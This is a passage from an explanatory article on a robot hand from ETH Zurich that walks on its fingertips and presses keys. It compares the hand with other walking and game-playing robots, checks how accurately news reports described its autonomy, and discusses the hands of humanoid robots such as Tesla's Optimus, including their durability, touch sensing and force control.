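Unlike the ETH hand, the Atari robot learned on the real machine. The program practised each of six games, including Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, in at least four runs of about five and a half hours, and it improved at all six. The runs took about 145 hours altogether, without human intervention. A robot that works a joystick cannot fall over while it learns, and each run covered only 600,000 camera frames, less than a thousandth of the steps in the ETH walking policy's simulated training.

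It can still wear out. In early versions, the plastic gears wore down, a plastic part broke, and jerky movements damaged the joystick. The researchers switched to metal parts, smoothed the movements and added what they call a reflex, in which the software stops a motor where it is and releases it for a thousandth of a second if its current rises above 1.2 amps. The ETH hand has a comparable safeguard, with a limit of 1 amp per joint and a separate program that checks for electrical faults, lost communication and excessive tilt.

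Atari games also keep running while the player decides what to do, unlike Sokoban. Javed and colleagues measured about 165 milliseconds, or about ten frames of the game, between a signal on the screen and the joystick's response, not counting the time a neural network needs to choose an action. The ETH hand took a median of 250 milliseconds from command to keystroke, excluding any time for a camera or a decision. It could play Sokoban at its own pace, but a fast game like Pong would be much harder.

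### Small differences between robots

Javed and colleagues also tested how well a trained program played on a different machine. The program practised six games for six hours each, and they then tested it on the same robot and on a second robot of the same design with another joystick. It did worse on the second robot in all six games. In Pong, it moved the paddle towards the ball but kept narrowly missing. When the researchers let the program continue learning on the second robot in two of the games, its play improved.

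This matters for the ETH hand because its policies had to cope with a larger change, from a simulated hand to a real one, and did not continue learning afterwards. The errors on the Up key look similar to those in Pong, where a movement goes in the right direction but ends slightly off target. However, the ETH policies had trained on many varied simulated hands, while the Atari program had practised with only one machine. It is not yet known whether the ETH policies would work equally well on a second WUJI hand, but a laboratory that owns two could test this fairly easily.

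A University of Sydney system shows how much of playing a video game can be done without a robot. In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026) pointed a camera at a computer screen and used a program to choose keys based on the camera's view. They first built mechanical key pressers, but these were noisy and each key needed its own. They replaced them with a small circuit board that sends keystrokes over USB instead of physically pressing keys. It holds each keystroke for 116 milliseconds, the average for human typists.

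The change from simulation to reality was difficult even without moving parts. A program trained in simulation did far worse than a person when it had to play through the camera. One trained on the real equipment reached about 49% of human-level performance after 10 million steps. Replacing the ETH operator with a camera and a learning program could therefore introduce new errors, although Sokoban's still pictures and unlimited thinking time would make the job easier.

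### Carmack's test for humanoid robots

John Carmack, the programmer best known for *Doom*, who also co-wrote *Physical Atari*, has proposed a stricter test for humanoid robots, in which the robot must pick up a joystick and learn to play an obscure game.

The test requires the robot to see, choose and act, and also to take hold of the controller by itself, with a hand that nobody designed for that purpose. The game must also be obscure, so that the robot cannot rely on a strategy from its makers or its training data. The Atari robot meets the requirement to learn the game, but its joystick is already mounted in it. The ETH hand has fingers suited to gripping a joystick, but it was using them to stand, and it learned nothing about the game. A robot that combined the two projects would still have to find the joystick and pick it up.

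### Four parts of autonomy

A robot can be "autonomous" in several ways. It may carry its own power, do its own computing, sense its surroundings without outside help, or choose its own goals and moves, and it can do any of these without the others. The Atari robot chooses its moves, but it sits on a table and depends on a desktop computer. The ETH hand carries its own battery and computer, but a person chose most of what it did.

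The choice of moves also has two levels, which the table separates. Someone or something has to decide to walk left or press Up, and then decide how 20 joints should turn to do it.

| Skill | Power and computing | Sensing | Goal | Direction, route or key | Finger movements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | On the hand | Joint and motion sensors on the hand | Operator | Operator, by gamepad | Policy |
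| Fall recovery | On the hand | Joint and motion sensors on the hand | Researchers, in advance | None needed | Policy |
| Pressing keys | On the hand | Joint and motion sensors on the hand, after an operator had lined up the keyboard | Operator | Operator | Policy |
| Pushing the cube | On the hand, apart from the camera system | Joint and motion sensors on the hand, plus an overhead camera | Researchers | Policy | Policy |

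Fall recovery comes closest to full autonomy. The goal is always the same, and once the attempt starts, the hand needs no commands or outside sensors. It is also the only one of the four skills that requires no information about the hand's surroundings beyond the ground under it.

When the hand walked, the operator sent it commands over a dedicated radio link. The hand did not depend on Wi-Fi to stay upright, but it could not have avoided a wall or the edge of a table by itself. With automatic steering, the operator chose only the heading.

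The policy had the most freedom in the cube test, where it chose its own route and the direction of each push, but it needed the overhead camera. In the keyboard test, the sensors were on the hand, but a person made the choices. None of the tests combined onboard sensing of an object with a free choice of what to do about it.

### How accurate the news reports were

Kazemipour and colleagues call their robot hand "untethered" and "self-contained" and say that an operator issued the commands in Sokoban. Öz reported this most plainly in ScienceAlert: "A human chose the moves; the hand operated the keyboard without visual feedback."

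Фокин's report of 18 September, one of the earliest, accurately said that the hand worked blind, pressed the arrow keys in the order the operator gave and sometimes needed the operator to straighten the keyboard. Its headline is less precise and calls the hand "independent". Beckendorf noted that the hand can't operate a keyboard by itself because it has no camera, but later used the phrase "autonomous hand" for the machine the researchers have in mind. The missing camera is only part of the reason the hand needs an operator, since a hand that could see the keys would still need someone or something to choose which ones to press.

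Landymore went further in Futurism, writing that the hand is autonomous, walks "all on its own" and "plays a game on a computer". DeGeurin wrote that it can play "a rudimentary computer game", which describes the game fairly but doesn't specify what the hand itself did. The headline of Leong's article refers to "Retro PC Games", but the researchers report only one game, Sokoban.

There is a reasonable case for this looser language, because the operator only directs the hand, while the policy controls its joints. The operator of the walking hand sends three numbers, for forward speed, sideways speed and turning. From these, the policy produces 20 changes in joint angle 50 times a second, or 1,000 a second, which no person could do with a gamepad. In the keyboard test, the operator chose one of four keys about every 2.3 seconds, and between choices the policy made roughly 2,300 changes to press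 the key and keep the hand standing.

The same is true of "all on its own" if it means without an arm, a cable or a person moving the fingers. Landymore uses the phrase to describe the hand walking on its fingertips, and that use is easy to defend. It would be wrong to take the phrase to mean that the hand decides where to go, but the word "autonomous" makes that misreading more likely.

The case is much weaker for the game. Walking is mostly a matter of balance and finger control, but in Sokoban these only carry out moves the player has already chosen. Someone who dictated chess moves to a friend at the board would not say that the friend had played the game, even if moving the pieces was physically difficult.

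In *Ta ręka robota potrafi chodzić na palcach. Twórcy wykorzystali AI* ("This robot hand can walk on its fingertips. Its makers used AI"), the Polish technology site Geekweek wrongly reported that the hand got through a level of a logic game by itself. The operator had supplied every move.

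## Sending a hand where the robot cannot go

Kazemipour, Zheng and Katzschmann propose that a larger robot could send its hand where its arm can't follow by setting it down near a narrow opening. The hand would walk in, work a control or move an object, and come back out for the robot to collect. Katzschmann told Öz that the hand could also inspect something inside.

The proposal makes sense only if four things are true:

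- The robot can release the hand and get it back.
- The hand can find its way to the job.
- The hand can do useful work there without an arm behind it.
- Sending the hand works better than using a longer arm or a separate small robot.

The ETH tests cover part of this, but the hand was not attached to an arm in any of them, and none took place in a confined space. Other walking hands provide some of the missing evidence.

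### Earlier hands that walk

Engineers were using robot fingers as legs by 2008, when Görner, Wimböck and colleagues described the German Aerospace Center's six-legged Crawler in *The DLR-Crawler*. Their institute had never built a walking robot, and using ready-made fingers was a quick way to start.

The Crawler's engineers built it from six identical fingers mounted around an aluminium frame about 25 centimetres long, rather than from a hand, so they could choose the position and angle of each finger. They calculated that tilting the base of a finger by 30 degrees would enlarge the area its tip could usefully reach by 60%, but settled on 15 degrees to leave enough height for stepping. The ETH researchers could not rearrange the fingers because they used a commercial hand, whose palm fixes the position of each one.

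Six legs also allow a simple gait that fast-walking insects use. Three legs stand in a triangle while the other three swing forward, and then they swap. The Crawler measured the forces in its joints and fingertips, and its software used these measurements to make each joint behave like a damped spring. A leg that landed early on a stone gave way a little, so the robot crossed gravel with a gait designed for flat ground. The ETH hand can't give way like this because its joints lock and it has no touch sensors. Katzschmann told Öz that muscle-like mechanisms could eventually let hands adjust their stiffness for gentler contact.

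The Crawler's cables kept it within 10 metres of its power supply and computer. That was no problem for a laboratory testbed, but a cable can snag in a confined space.

The robot hand most similar to ETH's comes from EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne. Xiao Gao, Aude Billard and their co-authors showed a prototype in 2024 and described the hand in *Nature Communications* in January 2026. Unlike the Crawler, it works as a hand on an arm and can also detach from the arm and walk.

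The hand's designers used a genetic algorithm to decide how many fingers it should have and where to put them, according to Bild's *Could You Lend Me a Hand?* (2024). Such an algorithm scores many designs in simulation, combines and slightly alters the best ones to make a new set, and repeats. The team had also built a digital library of human grasping postures, as Popular Science's *This robot hand can detach from its arm and crawl around* explains, and they searched for designs that were good at both gripping and crawling. Going from three fingers to five made crawling more efficient, but adding more helped little because each finger adds weight and can collide with its neighbours.

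The 2024 prototype had five fingers and used three of them to crawl while two held objects. Slashdot's *Researchers Develop Detachable Crawling Robotic Hand*, which quotes Science News, reports that in later tests the hand was most stable when it walked on four or five fingers and carried things with one or two. The support polygon, the area enclosed by the fingers on the ground, probably explains this. When a hand walking on three fingers lifts one, the two left on the ground form only a line, but a hand walking on four still has three on the ground to form a triangle.

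Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher, describes five-fingered and six-fingered versions of the hand. The hand can reproduce 33 types of human grasp and hold objects weighing up to 2 kilograms. Its fingers are identical and bend both ways, so either side can serve as the palm. In one test, it held a mustard bottle on one side and picked up a can of crisps with the other. After detaching from its arm, it collected up to three objects, one after another, and reattached itself without dropping them.

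Two other projects connect walking hands with humanoid robots. Kazemipour and colleagues cite Handoid, a hand-shaped robot from 2025 that detaches from a humanoid. For *Handroid*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a hand that turns into a small humanoid. Its thumb becomes the head, the index and little fingers become the arms, and the other two fingers become the legs. Two sliding mechanisms move the arms into place, so nobody has to swap parts.

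Handroid came closest to the sequence that the ETH researchers propose. It changed into a humanoid, detached from a robot arm, walked around an obstacle and pushed a box within the arm's reach. Then it changed back into a hand, reconnected, picked up a bottle and put it in the box. But this was a single demonstration on open ground, and Li and colleagues report no success rate for it. Handroid is also large for a hand. It weighs 2.05 kilograms, two and a half times as much as the ETH hand, and stands 33 centimetres tall as a humanoid.

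### Releasing the hand and getting it back

The ETH researchers have not shown how an arm would release the robot hand or reattach it. Öz lists automatic detachment and reconnection among their future goals.

The EPFL hand does both with a connector that Live Science's *Creepy robotic hand detaches at the wrist before scurrying away* calls a "snap-and-lock" system. Magnets help align the two halves, allowing for small errors in position, and a small motor then drives a bolt that keeps them locked together under load.

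Handroid uses an electromagnet without a bolt. When the current is on, the magnet holds a plate on the robot with a force of about 180 newtons, nine times the robot's weight of about 20 newtons. Li and colleagues chose this design because it connects faster than a mechanical lock, is simpler and needs less exact alignment. However, the hand would fall if the power failed. A heavy object held out to one side could also lever the plate off with much less than 180 newtons. A humanoid that lifts and carries things would probably be safer with a bolt.

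The ETH hand already carries a battery and a computer and receives its walking commands by radio, so a connector would not have to supply power or data, though a charging contact would be useful. Space could be a problem. According to DeGeurin, the electronics are near the point where the hand would normally join a wrist, and the connector would have to fit there too.

The hand could return to any spot within the arm's reach, and the arm could line up with it, so the hand would not need to dock precisely by itself either. A humanoid might even pick up the detached hand with its other hand.

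A bigger risk is that the hand never gets back to the opening. It recovered from 84% of its falls in the tests. If a failed recovery is final and each fall is independent of the others, the chance of getting up from three falls in a row is

0.84³ = 0.59,

or 59%. Losing the hand would leave the robot with one hand fewer and its owner without a $16,000 part, stuck in a place that was hard to reach to begin with. The EPFL hand may have less trouble with falls, because a hand with two palms has no wrong way up.

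### Finding the way in the dark

An operator can see the ETH hand while steering it across a lawn, but could not see it inside a pipe or behind a machine, where metal walls could also block the radio link. The hand has no camera, so it could not yet do the inspection work that Katzschmann mentions.

It could follow a planned route using only its heading and the time it has been walking, but errors would build up. In the steering tests, the researchers counted a heading as correct if it was within 5 degrees of the target. If the hand stayed 5 degrees off course while it walked 2 metres, it would end up

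2 × sin 5° = 0.17 m

to one side. That is nearly its own length, and more than enough to miss a switch. The hand also can't measure how far it has walked, so slipping fingertips would leave it short of its destination without any sign of this in the sensor readings.

Narrow spaces raise a problem even for a hand with a camera, because the walking policy never practised walking backwards. Its training commands covered forward speeds from 0 to 16 centimetres per second and nothing below zero. The hand would therefore have to turn round at a dead end. The fastest turn in the training commands was 0.45 radians per second. At that rate, a hand walking at its average speed follows a circle with a radius of

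0.093 / 0.45 = 0.21 m,

so it needs a gap more than 40 centimetres wide to make a U-turn. It may be able to turn more tightly at a lower speed, but the researchers do not report a test of this. They did train it to walk sideways in both directions, so it might be able to enter a straight tunnel sideways and come out the same way. Training a policy that can also reverse would be a better solution, and their method would probably need only a wider range of commands and more practice.

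The other projects have not solved navigation in confined spaces either. Kazemipour and colleagues say that vision guides the EPFL hand when it handles objects, but Bild reports that the team mostly controlled the 2024 prototype manually while testing an autonomous version. Nature Asia lists work in confined spaces as a topic for future research. In Handroid's real-world walking tests, a person triggered recorded movements with a gamepad or keyboard. The robot walked by repeating six poses, 0.045 seconds apart, and did not adjust them to its surroundings. Li and colleagues tested their learned walking policies only in simulation.

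### Working without an arm

The ETH tests most strongly support the idea that a hand can do useful work while standing on its own fingers. But the jobs were light, so an estimate of how much more the hand could do would be helpful.

Friction limits how hard it can push sideways. The machine weighs 8 newtons, and the researchers measured a friction coefficient of 0.88 for its fingertips, so they start to slip at about

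0.88 × 8 = 7.0 newtons.

If the object's friction coefficient is 0.3, as estimated earlier for the 41-gram plastic cube, a 7-newton push will keep about 2.4 kilograms sliding, nearly three times the hand's mass. The practical limit is lower because the hand may tip over before it slips when pushing something tall, and a dusty or oily floor gives it less grip.

Turning things would be harder. When the hand twists a knob, the knob twists the hand in the opposite direction, and only friction under the supporting fingertips resists this. If those fingertips stand 5 centimetres from the centre, the largest twist they can resist is about

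7.0 N × 0.05 m = 0.35 newton-metres.

A light dial needs less than this, but a stiff valve may need much more, and then the hand would turn instead of the valve. A hand on an arm avoids the problem because the arm and the robot's body hold it in place.

The two Swiss hands differ most clearly in their ability to fetch objects. The ETH hand pushed its cube but did not pick it up. In a pipe, pushing an object moves it further in, unless the hand can squeeze past and push from the other side. Handroid had room to walk behind its box. The EPFL hand can grip an object and carry it back, which suits the uses its designers suggest. For example, Gao has proposed sending it to remove dropped objects from a water pipe or a submarine's engine room, according to Smithsonian magazine's *This Detachable Robotic Hand Can Scurry Around and Grasp Objects*.

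Carrying would also be harder for a hand with unequal fingers. If the ETH hand held an object with its little finger, it would have to walk on the other four, and each time it lifted its thumb it would be balancing on three fingertips in a shallow row. On a hand with its fingers spaced evenly around the palm, the remaining three would form a wider triangle.

### A longer arm or a smaller robot

Kazemipour and colleagues do not compare their hand with other ways of reaching the same places, so this part of the argument has the least evidence.

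When the hand stands with its fingers spread, it is probably wider than the forearm that would normally carry it, so most openings that admit the hand would also admit the arm. Detaching the hand can help only where the job is too far inside for the arm to reach, or round a corner. Billard's examples in EPFL's announcement, reaching under furniture and behind shelves, are of this kind. Gao told Euronews (*This robotic hand crawls away, grabs objects and reattaches*, 2026) that a factory might send the hand into an industrial pipeline.

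Thinner robots already exist for long, winding passages too narrow for a walking hand. In *Skin that Crawls*, Mannion describes soft, vine-like robots from the University of California, San Diego, that are only millimetres in size and found their way through a model of a jet engine. Where there is more room, a robot could fly to the object. *Hand-like autonomous flying robot for airborne grasping and interaction* describes a flying robot that can pick up a tissue with its fingertips or hold a water bottle against its palm. On a smooth floor, a small wheeled vehicle with a gripper would probably be faster than a hand and less likely to fall over.

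The best argument for sending the hand is that the robot already has it. The ETH module adds 80 grams, and a connector would add a little more. A separate robot needs its own motors and gripper, and it takes up space on the larger robot's body even though it may rarely be used. A humanoid that finds a tripped switch behind a cabinet during a maintenance round could send its hand without waiting for someone to bring special equipment.

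This reasoning holds for rare or unexpected jobs. If a factory has to inspect the same pipe every week, a machine built for that pipe will almost certainly do it better.

### The two Swiss hands compared

| | EPFL hand | ETH Zurich hand |
|---|---|---|
| **Origin** | Purpose-built | Commercial hand with an added module |
| **Fingers** | Five or six identical fingers that bend both ways | Opposed thumb and four unequal fingers |
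| **Gait** | Repeating cycle found by a genetic algorithm | Learned policy that adjusts the joints 50 times a second |
| **Power** | Not specified in EPFL's announcement | Battery on the hand |
| **Grasping** | 33 human grasp types, and carries objects while crawling | Not tested; pressed keys and pushed a cube |
| **Detachment** | Leaves its arm and reconnects | Not shown |
| **Sensing** | Vision guides its handling of objects | Joint and motion sensors, plus an overhead camera for the cube |

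The EPFL team has shown more of what a robot would need to send out its hand and get it back. The ETH researchers leave the releasing, fetching and reconnecting for later.

The ETH hand is further along in other ways. It can get up after a fall, and it has operated a device made for people. It also adjusts its gait in response to its sensor readings, whereas a fixed gait repeats the same movements even if a finger slips, unless other software corrects them.

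Gao and his co-authors asked what shape a hand should have if it must both grip and walk. Kazemipour and colleagues instead started with a human-shaped robot hand and asked whether software could make it walk, so they needed a reward that suits unequal fingers. Their result matters most to people who already have such a robot hand and do not want to replace it.

### Whether a walking hand should look human

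A symmetrical hand is better for walking because its fingers can take equal turns and what it learns on one side carries over to the other. It can also start walking in several directions without changing its gait much.

The EPFL hand's symmetry also helps it grip. Any two of its fingers can act as a thumb and index finger, so it can hold several things at once and pick them up from either side. With six fingers, it can unscrew the cap of a large bottle by itself, which usually takes a person two hands.

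Wider evidence suggests that robots often don't need a human-shaped hand. In *Do Robots Really Need Anthropomorphic Hands?*, Fabisch, Zai El Amri and colleagues (2025) reviewed commercial hands and the skills researchers had demonstrated with different designs. They concluded that three fingers are often a good compromise between simplicity and skill, and that two opposing pairs of fingers, or a sixth finger, can make a hand more dexterous. They cite people born with six working fingers who can tie their shoelaces with one hand.

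Their examples from competitions also support simpler designs. The winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge used suction. In the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a disaster-response contest, 15 of the 25 teams used simple hands with three or four fingers, and none used a human-shaped hand with a motor for every joint. At the Cybathlon, a contest for assistive technology, a contestant with a hook worked by body movements won the race for powered arm prostheses.

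These contests are weaker evidence than they seem. They took place about a decade ago, when complex hands were harder to control and more likely to break, so teams had good reason to avoid them whatever their potential. Learned control has since improved a great deal. For example, researchers have trained the WUJI hand to use scissors and a screwdriver.

Fabisch and colleagues also found that a flexible wrist, and fingers that can spread apart, often matter more than the number of fingers. Every detached hand, including the symmetrical ones, is at a disadvantage here because it loses its wrist when it leaves the arm. It can then tilt its palm only by bending the fingers it stands on.

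The main argument for the human shape is that it lets robots do people's jobs without special equipment, which is why companies such as Figure and Tesla copy it, as Popular Science explains. Scissors, triggers and door handles suit a hand with one thumb and fingers on one side. Human-shaped hands are also on sale already. A humanoid's maker could add walking to one with a small module and new software, whereas switching to a symmetrical hand would mean replacing the part the robot uses for most of its work.

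A symmetrical hand can use at least some human tools. The six-fingered EPFL hand, for example, can drive a screw into wood with an ordinary screwdriver. But its fingers bend both ways, and Nancy Pollard, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who did not work on the hand, said such fingers may not press as hard as human ones, according to Smithsonian magazine. She also said she saw little evidence of the hand manipulating objects it was holding. A humanoid at work would have to shift a screwdriver into a better grip as well as hold it, and shifting it is harder.

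The choice of design should probably depend on how often the hand leaves the arm. If a humanoid uses its hands on the arm all day and sends one behind a cabinet once a month, a weaker grip would hurt it more than better walking would help, so the ETH approach makes sense. A machine that spends most of its time fetching things from pipes has little use for a human-shaped hand and would do better with six identical fingers.

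## What humanoid robots' hands still lack

DeGeurin wrote in the subtitle of the Popular Science article that the walking hand "could help future humanoid robots". Humanoid robots' current hands wear out quickly, detect little of what they touch, control force poorly, cost a lot and take a great deal of data to train. The ETH Zurich result helps mainly with training, and so far only for walking, pressing keys and pushing a cube.

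### Tesla's trouble with hands

The best-documented case is Tesla, which is developing a humanoid called Optimus. Teslarati reported that on the company's earnings call for the third quarter of 2025, chief executive Elon Musk spoke at length about the hand, fingers and forearm, and called making such a hand "an incredibly difficult thing". According to The Next Web's *Musk says Optimus will be the hardest product Tesla has ever scaled*, Musk acknowledged in January 2026 that no Optimus was yet doing useful work in Tesla's factories. More than 1,000 of the robots were there to collect training data.

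In September 2026, The Information's *Tesla's Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* reported that Optimus output had risen roughly tenfold in a few months, but that Tesla still struggled to build the robots reliably. Gil (2026), in *Tesla Wants to Build 20,000 Optimus Robots a Week*, puts August's output at several hundred a week, far below that goal. Tangermann (2026), in *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot*, attributes the trouble to the hands' durability and assembly, and adds that Tesla kept most of the robots for testing and data collection.

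These articles rely on The Information's unnamed sources, but Tesla confirmed the main point a month later. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that an Optimus engineer called the hand one of the hardest pieces of hardware, and that Musk agreed it was the main issue. Fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects but also survive constant wear, and unlike skin, they cannot heal. Musk now expects the first deliveries to outside customers around the end of 2027. Before then, Tesla has to make sure the robot does not wear out after a month of use.

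The Optimus hand also differs from the WUJI hand in where its motors are, which limits what Tesla could borrow from ETH. Patent analyses cited in *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* indicate that 25 motors in each forearm pull the tendons that move the fingers and wrist, so a hand detached at the wrist would leave its motors behind. Figure and 1X, two other humanoid makers, also use tendons. A walking hand would suit humanoids with motors inside the hand, such as a reference design for NVIDIA's GR00T software that has two Sharpa Wave hands.

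### Measuring dexterity

Dexterity is skill in using the fingers to hold, move and turn objects. Engineers often judge it from a hand's specifications, such as the number of joints or how far the fingers reach, but these describe only what the hand might be able to do. Hands are also difficult to compare this way because developers report different specifications. In *A Benchmark of Dexterity for Anthropomorphic Robotic Hands*, Liconti, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give the example of two hands, both described in *Nature Communications*, whose developers reported only one measurement in common, the space the fingers could reach.

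Some practical tests are now so easy that they no longer separate good hands from mediocre ones. One popular list contains 33 types of human grasp, and hands that cost a few hundred dollars can now reproduce all of them. BiDexHand reproduces all 33 with an average peak fingertip force of 2.14 newtons, a seventh of the WUJI hand's.

Liconti and colleagues, who include Katzschmann and others from his laboratory, define dexterity as performance on a fixed set of tasks. Their benchmark, POMDAR, appeared in April 2026. It has 18 tasks, and any laboratory can 3D-print the equipment:

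- **Moving an object along a guide.** In some tasks the hand wiggles an object up a rod past notches set at increasing angles. In others it works an object along a curved rail, or opens and closes scissors or chopsticks as it goes.
- **Turning an object.** The hand rotates a stick or wheel in repeated steps, spins a geared toy, or unscrews a plastic thread.
- **Grasping.** The hand picks up cylinders, balls and discs of various sizes and carries them elsewhere.

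The guides stop an operator from using the arm, the palm or gravity to do the fingers' work. They also make progress easy to count. The score for each task is

score = 0.8 × correctness + 0.2 × speed.

Correctness is the share of the task that the hand completes, such as three notches out of four. In the grasping tasks, it is 0 if the object stays where it was, 0.5 if the hand lifts and then drops it, and 1 if the object reaches its new place. Speed is the average time people need divided by the time the robot needs. The human times come from six volunteers who each attempted every task three times.

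Suppose people need 5 seconds for a task and a robot hand completes it in 50. Its speed is 0.1, so it scores

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82.

A hand that took 5 seconds but completed only three quarters of the task would score

0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.80.

Liconti and colleagues chose these weights because completing such tasks at all is still difficult. They describe the score as a measure of throughput, but that overstates how well it reflects output, since a factory would get a tenth of the work from the hand that scores 0.82.

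No one has yet ranked different makers' hands. Liconti and colleagues tested only the ORCA, an open-source hand that Katzschmann helped to develop, and locked some of its joints to create four versions. The simplest used a thumb and one finger with five degrees of freedom, while the full version had five fingers and 16 degrees of freedom. One person controlled all four with a motion-capture glove and made 20 recorded attempts at each task, or 1,140 in total after a few exclusions.

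Adding a third finger made grasping much better. Going from three fingers to five helped little when the fingers could not move sideways. Some tasks, including the one with chopsticks, were possible only when the thumb or fingers could move sideways. All four versions of the hand did about equally well with the scissors, and none could reliably turn an object while keeping it suspended. The findings on sideways movement fit the earlier review by Fabisch and others, which found that the ability to spread the fingers often matters more than extra fingers.

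The scores also depend on how well the controls track the operator's fingers, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the hand is poor. When the operator used an Apple Vision Pro headset instead of the glove, scores fell on the tasks tested with both, mainly because the operator's thumb often hid the other fingers from the headset's cameras.

Researchers could test the WUJI hand on the POMDAR benchmark if they mounted it on an arm, but Kazemipour and colleagues report no such test and no grasping. The benchmark cannot score what their hand did because it requires an arm to carry the hand and leaves out pushing.

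### What the best hands can already do

The shortfalls are easy to overstate, because the best hands are now very capable for a few minutes at a time. These are some of the leading designs, mostly with figures from makers and the press collected in *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*:

| Hand | Degrees of freedom | Motors | Touch sensing | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WUJI Hand | 20 | Inside the hand | None | About $16,000 |
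| Unitree Dex5-S | 22 | Inside the hand | On the Pro version | About $6,500 |
| Sharpa Wave | 22 | Inside the hand | Array on each finger | Not given in the survey |
| Xiaomi's hand | 21 | 26 motors, partly with tendons | 1,500 sensing points | Not given |
| Figure 03 | About 20 | In the forearm | Fingertips, plus a camera in the palm | Not given |
| Tesla Optimus V3 | 22, plus the wrist | In the forearm | Fingertips | Not given |

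Most of the newest designs have 20 to 22 degrees of freedom. Xiaomi studied 1,827 factory procedures and found that hands with 17 to 21 achieved 15% to 38% more stable grasps than simpler ones, and that there was little to gain beyond 23. More joints are therefore unlikely to be what humanoids need most.

At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, teams had five minutes for each of eight hand tasks, including picking up beans with tweezers, connecting cables and weighing out 20 grams of powder to within half a gram. Autonomous runs counted twice as much as remotely controlled ones, but teams found it much harder to qualify autonomously. In a separate test, surgeons used a remotely controlled humanoid with a fairly simple commercial hand to remove gallbladders from live pigs.

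Robots can also do many tasks without an operator. Using one learned policy, a robot hand picked up 94.6% of 512 real objects, and another hand learned to spin more than ten pen-like objects between its fingers. Some factories already use robot hands to assemble tiny motors in cycles of about ten seconds. But when researchers tested several general-purpose robot policies on DexVerse, a simulated benchmark, nearly all of them failed at fine contact tasks.

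The mechanics of robot hands are ahead of the software that controls them. A person controlling a hand with a glove can often make it do more than the robot's own software can.

### Durability

A warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day, while makers rate leading hands for 300,000 to 500,000 cycles, according to the November survey. A hand rated for 300,000 would reach its limit after

300,000 / 10,000 = 30 days

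at the higher rate, or 38 days at the lower one. This is only a rough guide, since makers test with different loads and define failure differently. Heavy loads can shorten a hand's life drastically. Companies that install robots report that some popular hands fail after about 50 grasps of a 5-kilogram object.

Leverage helps to explain why. If a fingertip presses with 15 newtons at a distance of 8 centimetres from the knuckle, the turning force at the knuckle is

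15 × 0.08 = 1.2 newton-metres.

A gear with a radius of 5 millimetres has to resist this with a force of

1.2 / 0.005 = 240 newtons

at its teeth, about the weight of a 24-kilogram object. The gear has to be small to fit inside the finger, so this force acts on a small area of metal thousands of times a day. Putting the motors in the forearm leaves room for bigger parts, but the tendons then rub and stretch. Figure found that the forearm was the most common point of failure when it tried its robots at a BMW plant.

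Walking is a natural way to test the endurance of robot fingers, but it loads them fairly lightly. The ETH machine weighs 8 newtons, about a sixth as much as the 5-kilogram object that breaks some hands. However, its locked joints pass the shock of each landing into the gears, and nobody has measured how this affects the gears over time.

The published tests are too short to show how durable the hand is. If each of the 21 measured runs covered the whole 1.3-metre mat, they add up to about five minutes of walking. Even at 3.5 steps a second, each finger would have taken only about 1,000 steps. At that rate, a finger would need 24 hours of continuous walking to reach 300,000 steps, although a step and a grasp do not wear a finger equally. Kazemipour and colleagues report neither the hand's total running time nor any repairs.

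Walking would also add wear to a humanoid's hand, though an occasional walk behind a cabinet would add little compared with 10,000 grasps a day. A bad fall onto concrete could do more damage than the walking.

Engineers have begun to plan for failure when they design robot hands. The ORCA hand's joints pop out of place before they break. It has run for 10,000 cycles without a fault, which is impressive for a research hand, but a hand working in a warehouse would do about that many in a day.

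### Touch

People feel a glass start to slip and tighten their grip before thinking about it. A camera is a poor substitute for touch because the fingers hide the points of contact.

Robot hands detect contact in several ways. The cheapest sensors are skins whose electrical resistance changes under pressure. Others measure changes in a magnetic field or in electric charge as the skin deforms. The most detailed sensors use a small camera inside a soft fingertip, as in the Braille keyboard experiment. Figure reports that its fingertips can detect a force equal to the weight of 3 grams.

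Touch helps with some tasks. The survey describes a system called RealDexUMI that, across eight tasks, succeeded in 88.75% of its attempts with touch and 70% without it. In another project, training on 500 hours of recordings from gloves with touch sensors raised the success rate on four contact tasks from 22.5% to 57.5%.

A robot hand can sometimes manage with few touch sensors or none. Researchers cut the touch sensors on a Shadow Hand from 92 to 21 and kept 93% of its performance. A policy called HORA rotated dozens of real objects in a robot hand using only joint readings, from which it estimated each object's properties. It had trained only on simulated cylinders.

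The ETH policies receive no touch readings. Motor currents could give a rough idea of the load on a joint, but they go only to the safety program. During training, only the critic received the simulated contact forces at the fingertips. Joint and motion readings were enough for walking on gravel and pressing keys, but they would probably not be enough for picking up a ripe berry, because the hand has to detect a very small force before it crushes the fruit.

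Adding touch sensors would also make the ETH training method harder to use, because the method depends on an accurate simulation and touch is difficult to simulate. In one experiment, a LEAP hand that had learned in simulation to grasp by touch alone succeeded in only 27% of its attempts with 20 real objects. Touch sensors also differ between makers, so data from one hand often transfers poorly to another.

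A walking hand has a further problem, because it puts its weight on its most delicate sensors. A soft fingertip skin would have to survive gravel and metal grating and still detect a few grams. Replaceable skins might solve this. Tangermann reports that Tesla is developing a "sensing glove" that can be swapped quickly, instead of relying on sensors built into the hand.

### Force control

Most robot fingers, including those of the ETH hand, follow position commands. Against a hard object, a finger cannot reach its target, and the force it applies is roughly

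force = stiffness × distance between the target and the surface.

Suppose a camera misjudges an object's position, so that the fingertip's target lies 1 millimetre inside the object. A finger with a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre will press with 10 newtons, while one with a stiffness of 0.5 will press with only 0.5 newtons. The same error can crush an egg with the stiffer finger but not with the softer one. A stiff finger therefore needs either a very accurate estimate of where the object's surface is or a quick way to sense the force and back off.

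Backing off has to happen fast. Earlier measurements suggest that the ETH hand's joints lag their commands by about 72 milliseconds. An object that slips free falls

½ × 9.8 × 0.072² = 0.025 metres

in that time, or 2.5 centimetres. By then it may already have left the fingers.

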